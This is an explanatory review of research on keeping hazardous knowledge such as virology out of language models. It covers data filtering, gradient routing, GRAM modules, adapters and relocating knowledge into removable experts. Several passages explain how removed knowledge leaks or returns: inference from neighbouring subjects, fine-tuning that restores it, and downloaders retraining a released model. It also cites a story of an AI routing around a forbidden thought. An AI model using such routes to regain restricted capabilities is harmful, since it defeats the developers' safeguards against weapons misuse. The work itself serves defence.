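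It is also hard to know in advance how well a filter will work. Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter whose second step used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their most accurate classifier in tests on artificial documents. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. Developers may discover such a failure only after paying for a full training run.

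A classifier also flags text about a subject, but a model may become good at the subject from other text. A statistics chapter that never mentions viruses could help a model interpret experiments on them. Removing all the text that helps would take much of science out of the training data.

Larger models may learn more from the documents a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied filters meant to improve the quality of web text rather than to remove a subject. Adding documents with their words in random order to the training data harmed a model with 15 million weights, but usually helped a model with 330 million weights if it was trained for long enough. "France" and "Paris" still appear together in scrambled text, and a larger model can apparently use that.

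Mohri and colleagues measured general text prediction, so their result doesn't show that a model can learn a removed subject from the little text about it that remains. But it supports Rathi and Radford's warning that filtering might become more effective only up to some model size, then less effective as larger models learn dangerous abilities from a handful of examples. Casper and colleagues also say it is unknown whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly extensive filtering.

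### Working it out

Even a filter that made no mistakes would leave in everything that other subjects imply about the missing one. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien's forum summary of his results, argued that a capable model could rebuild the removed knowledge from general physics and chemistry, perhaps with clues from news reports and fiction. The commenter compared this to Soares's story of the AI that returns to a forbidden thought using methods it also needs for other work.

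Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested a simple kind of reconstruction in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. No single distance revealed the city, but a person with a map could locate it by combining several. The model had no map and the examples appeared separately in training, yet afterwards it could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained only on inputs and outputs could define the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

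A 2025 follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers showed that models can also draw conclusions about themselves. A model fine-tuned on examples of risky choices described itself as inclined to take risks, although none of the examples contained such a description.

These experiments show that a model may still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it is removed from the training data. But the model had much less to reconstruct than it would if a whole subject had been filtered out. It already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to discover that the code referred to it. Arithmetic functions and biased coins were also familiar. A model trained without virology would have to work out the ideas as well as connect them.

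The filtering experiments are a more direct test of whether models can infer a missing subject. Filtered models mostly fall further behind unfiltered ones as they grow, which suggests that they can't easily do so. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the effect was largely limited to those families. They conclude that their models needed examples from a family to become good at it, and didn't readily generalise from the others.

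They also found some evidence of transfer from non-viral to viral proteins. When they fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins, the same kind of fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. It also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. Still, a developer who removed every viral protein and later fine-tuned on permitted data would have unintentionally restored part of the ability.

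How much a model can infer probably depends on the subject. Mathematics follows from its axioms, and a strong enough model could rediscover a missing theorem. Much of biology consists of what happened to evolve and what particular experiments found. Reasoning can suggest which results are plausible, but it often can't establish which one is true. A model would need measurements for that, and might get them from a laboratory or from papers the filter missed.

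Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a real filter. The experiments so far used small models and mostly tested whether they could predict text or pick an answer. Frontier models can reason for hours and have solved math problems that had been open for decades. An informative test would give a frontier-sized filtered model as much time to reason as it could use, but no search tools, and compare it with an unfiltered model of the same size.

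## Can a subject be confined to a removable part of the network?

A model learns from whatever a filter misses, and even a perfect filter makes the model useless to a vaccine researcher who needs the missing subject. Several research groups have tried to avoid both problems by letting the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that they can later delete. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a part, because it tends to spread skills over neurons that also do other things, so the researchers had to control where in the network the learning happened.

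### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic method. After a network makes a prediction, training works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this backward signal by numbers the researchers choose for each kind of data. A 1 lets the signal through and a 0 blocks it, so weights that the signal can't reach don't learn from that example. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

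In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network compressed each image into 32 numbers and then tried to redraw the image from them. Routing let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. Afterwards, a separate network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw the digits 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, even a network trained on only half of the digits learns an encoding good enough to redraw the other half.

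The method also works on examples that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model in which the word "California" could affect only one number in the activity of certain layers. The words most closely associated with that number later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed any of these. They call this absorption. They suggest that the routed examples create features in the chosen part of the network that also help to predict related text. Once these features have reduced the error on that text, little error is left to train the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

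Cloud and colleagues got a less clean result when they tested the method on virology. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of biology papers, but brief retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. They then retrained the model on two of the biology papers to see whether the knowledge would return. On biology papers, the model's prediction penalty was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the method had separated more than a list of words.

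### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the backward signal in the middle of a network has side effects. It changes what earlier layers learn, and the unwanted text can still update some weights outside the chosen part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided this by calculating every gradient as usual and blocking only the final change to the weights:

θ → θ − η m g

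As before, θ are the weights, η is the step size and *g* is the gradient. When the text is about the unwanted subject, the mask *m* is 1 for weights in the removable part and 0 for all others. When the text is definitely about something else, the researchers switch off the removable part, so the rest of the network must learn to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole network normally.

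In one experiment, researchers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. The removable part consisted of 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with the removable part was worse at biology, once that part was taken out, than either of these. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the more strictly filtered model did, but it learned general knowledge roughly 6% more slowly.

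The removal was about as hard to undo as filtering. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to reach the biology performance of an ordinary model, the same as the strictly filtered model. The model without biology articles needed 85 million. An ordinary model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network when some of the unwanted text has no label. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the removable part was deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. If they had filtered the training data instead, all of the unlabelled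 Spanish would have leaked. Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

### GRAM

Selective gradient masking gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the subject and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that gives many more versions.

GRAM starts with a Transformer, the standard kind of network for language models, in which each layer contains a large block of neurons. It adds one much smaller block, or module, to every layer for each restricted subject. In a model with 800 million weights, the original block had 6,400 neurons and each module had 640. The output of these blocks is

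h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the activity entering the blocks, E₁ is the original block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. The original block is always on. It makes up the core together with the attention heads and other shared weights.

During training, the label on the text determines which parts are active and which parts learn. These were the rules for the larger experiments:

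| Text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, plus one random module 20% of the time | All active parts |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module every time, the core half of the time |
| No label (one experiment only) | The core and every module | All parts |

Activating a random module on general text teaches the core to work equally well whichever modules are on. Letting the core learn from some of the virology text makes the model better at virology, but it also puts some of that knowledge outside the module.

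After training, the developer can switch each module on or off separately. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 separate training runs to produce with filtering. The modules also work together. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though, when every text had a label, it had never trained with all four on.

Whether this limits what the model understands depends on who has the weights. A company that runs all 16 versions on its own computers still has the full model. But an outsider who talks to a version without virology can't bring out that knowledge with any prompt, because it is absent from the computation. If the company deletes the virology module and publishes the rest, nobody who downloads the model gets that module.

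### Measuring what a model has lost

It is hard to compare penalties across subjects, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* therefore converts each penalty into a compute ratio. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the text, and the researchers record how its penalty on each subject falls during training. They then find the point at which the baseline was as good as the model they are testing:

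compute ratio = baseline training needed to match the model ÷ baseline's full training

For example, one GRAM model trained on children's stories scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines when that module was off, meaning it predicted them as well as the baseline did 61% of the way through training. A score of 1 means a model matches the finished baseline, and a score above 1 means it does better.

A low compute ratio can correspond to a small difference in penalty, because the penalty falls more slowly as training goes on. For example, if the baseline's penalty after *s* steps is proportional to s^(−0.1), a model with a compute ratio of 0.61 has a penalty only about 5% higher than the finished baseline's.

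### How GRAM compares with filtering

The stories covered 48 topics, and four of them had their own modules. On topics whose modules were on, a GRAM model with 26 million weights had an average compute ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On removed topics, the scores were 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, and they rose to 0.86 and 0.87 after brief retraining on those topics. An unlearning method applied to a finished model did much worse, because the same retraining raised its score on removed topics from 0.84 to 0.98.

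The 800-million-weight model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. It trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each restricted subject. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on both retained and removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the computation needed to produce five versions by filtering.

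GRAM's advantage over filtering was largest when the researchers hid half of the labels from a model with 400 million weights. On removed subjects, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. The filtered model had to treat all unlabelled text as general text, so it learned a lot about the subjects it was supposed to lack. GRAM trained on the same text with every module on, and the relevant module seems to have absorbed much of that knowledge. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

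Hiding labels at random probably made the test too easy. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a virology experiment described in a novel, and a module may be least likely to absorb these. The Wikipedia experiment offers some reassurance, because its labels came from a real classifier. That classifier gave each article only one topic, so a good deal of biology must have remained in articles with other labels.

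GRAM also kept up with filtering as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with the same growing gap to the baseline on removed subjects. As with filtering, though, the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They had also changed how their software combined gradients for the largest GRAM model, which made it unexpectedly good at the subject it was meant to keep.

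### What is left after the deletion

None of these scores is close to zero, but that isn't mainly a failure of the method. Even the filtered models, which had never read a story on a removed topic, scored 0.78, because they had learned English and how stories work from the other topics.

One prompt described a boy called Samuel who wakes to a strange whirring noise. With the module for alien stories on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote that Samuel looked out of his window and saw tiny robots working in the fields. The second continuation is good English and fits the prompt, so the model must still have predicted most of the words in a real alien story quite well.

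The same was true of scientific text. When the researchers removed virology and tested the model on a sentence about a herpes virus, it had become much worse at predicting words like "latency" and "viral" but hardly any worse at ordinary words and grammar. A compute ratio averages over both kinds of word, so a score of 0.60 on virology doesn't mean the model kept 60% of its knowledge of viruses, and it might have kept almost none.

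In the stories, the results also depended heavily on what the core was allowed to learn. When text on the four topics never updated the core, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained ones. When that text always updated the core, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. So the model learned the topics best when they shared the most of the network with other text, but the developer could then remove much less of what it had learned about them.

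A related method gives a better idea of which facts survive. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used its own random 100 from the pool. They didn't block any updates to the shared neurons, but an article's own neurons learned its facts first because few other articles interfered with them, which left little for the shared neurons to learn.

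Switching off one article's neurons removed most of the facts that appeared only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. Some facts found only in that article survived too. A model trained without the article could also predict these, presumably from related facts or similar articles. This is a small, real example of Bostrom's worry that harmless data may imply what a developer has left out. It isn't alarming, because the models only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than a few plausible wrong ones. But knowledge can't be confined to a removable part if the rest of the network can work it out.

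### Adding the subject later

A developer can also train a base model without the restricted subjects and add them later, much as O'Brien proposed. The developer makes branches of the base model and trains each on one subject, mixed with some general text so that the branch keeps what it already knows. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested two versions of this. In one, each branch was a complete copy of the model. In the other, the base model's weights stayed frozen and each branch was a LoRA adapter, which consists of the same kind of small additions that can spread bad advice through a model. The adapters for the 800-million-weight model used about 128 pairs of lists of numbers per layer instead of one.

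Both versions performed nearly as well as filtering. Deleting an adapter restores the original base model, which never learned the subject, so leakage into the core is not a concern.

This is the clearest working case of a capped system. The base model's breadth stops where the developer chose before training began, and each branch adds one restricted subject. The branches stayed poor at the other restricted subjects. For example, a branch trained on virology did not become good at nuclear physics.

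This is still a modest test of a cap on breadth. Each branch trained on only about 40 million tokens on its subject, and was tested on predicting text, not reasoning. Training on mathematics can make a model much better at using what it already knows about other subjects, and long training in a branch might do the same. The result also depends on leaving the subjects out from the beginning.

GRAM did better than the adapters in two respects. Switching on several adapters at once made the model worse at every subject, and with half the labels missing, the adapters scored 0.85 on removed subjects, no better than filtering. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well after pretraining than during it. Branching is much simpler, though, because the developer can pretrain as usual after filtering the data. It may well be the better choice for a company with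 reliable labels and only one or two sensitive subjects.

### Why ordinary experts don't separate subjects

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many separate blocks of neurons called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. If one expert contained the model's knowledge of virology and another its knowledge of law, a developer could remove the virology by deleting that expert.

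Experts don't usually divide the work by subject. *RouterInterp* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the model Mixtral, which found that text from very different sources went to much the same experts and concluded that the choice of expert depended more on grammar than on topic. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes the experts in a model's later layers as specialists in very small tasks, such as closing a bracket in a mathematical formula, a task that comes up in physics, economics and virology.

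Nothing in ordinary training makes an expert stick to one subject. The router learns to pick whichever experts reduce the penalty, and developers usually add another penalty for using the experts unequally. If that second penalty is applied to a few documents at a time, it pushes the router to spread even a single virology paper over many experts.

Some individual neurons do specialise in one subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the neurons that a model called OLMoE used most in different subjects. On average, two subjects shared about 24% of these neurons. The overlap rose to 48% when the comparison covered only words that occur in every subject, so the model still used many different neurons for the same word in different subjects. But the specialised neurons sit inside experts that serve several subjects. Deleting a whole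 expert would damage the model's understanding of other subjects and probably leave much of the unwanted one in place.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, and made all the tokens in a document choose from the same limited pool of experts. Because a document is usually about one subject, groups of experts came to specialise by subject without anyone labelling the text. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the model's score on that subject fell by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

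This is useful for running a large model on a small computer, but it is weaker evidence that a subject can be removed. It shows that a few experts are enough to handle a subject. To remove the subject, a developer needs to know that the remaining experts can't handle it, and they may have learned much of it too.

### Relocating knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be part of pretraining, so it can't help with models that already exist. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining.

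1. They find the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. They copy these into new experts and weaken the originals.
2. They train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The old experts gradually forget what they knew about the hazardous subject because nothing reinforces it.
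3. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
4. They delete the new experts and use a mild unlearning method to clean up what is left.

In a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, deleting the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a test of general knowledge by less than three. After the clean-up, the model scored 32.4% on the biology test, compared with 83.2% for the original model and about 25% for guessing.

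These results fill gaps in the work on GRAM. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* measured only how well models predict text. That usually tracks ability at real tasks, but it may not show whether someone could still get dangerous help. Jin and colleagues tested whether models could answer multiple-choice questions correctly, though this is also very different from a laboratory project.

The other gap is that nobody has reported what happens to a GRAM model when its developers later teach it to follow instructions or train it by reinforcement learning, which might strengthen or weaken the separation. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, its score on the biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score of a model treated with the best of the older unlearning methods rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, Jin and colleagues kept the removable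 experts attached during this training and deleted them again afterwards, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. A company could do that before release, but someone who downloads the released model and retrains it has no such experts to delete, and may recover more of that knowledge.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) also applied gradient routing after pretraining, in models with up to 32 billion weights. They used it to remove a bad behaviour rather than a subject.

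### Subjects that may not come apart

Frontier models are far larger than any of these and learn from far more text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises the work on GRAM, says that the company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The method would complicate training, which is already difficult and expensive.

A larger training run would not solve the problem of entangled subjects. Modules avoid one form of it, because a developer can put the virology that helps make vaccines and the virology that helps make weapons in the same module, then decide who may use it. But virology also depends on cell biology, genetics and statistics. If these stay in the core, a model without the module still has much of what it needs to understand viruses. Moving them into the module would prevent the model from tutoring ordinary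 students in biology without it. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing could isolate a smaller set of abilities than a filter can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it.

The subjects in these experiments were also fairly easy to separate from the rest of the training data. Biology made up less than 4% of the Wikipedia text, and each of GRAM's four scientific and technical subjects made up about 0.25% of its training data. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie would need a removable module for knowledge of human minds, and it is hard to see what would be left to train the core on, because almost everything people write contains some evidence of what they know, want or believe. For example, a chemistry textbook that explains some parts twice is evidence of what the writer believes students find difficult.
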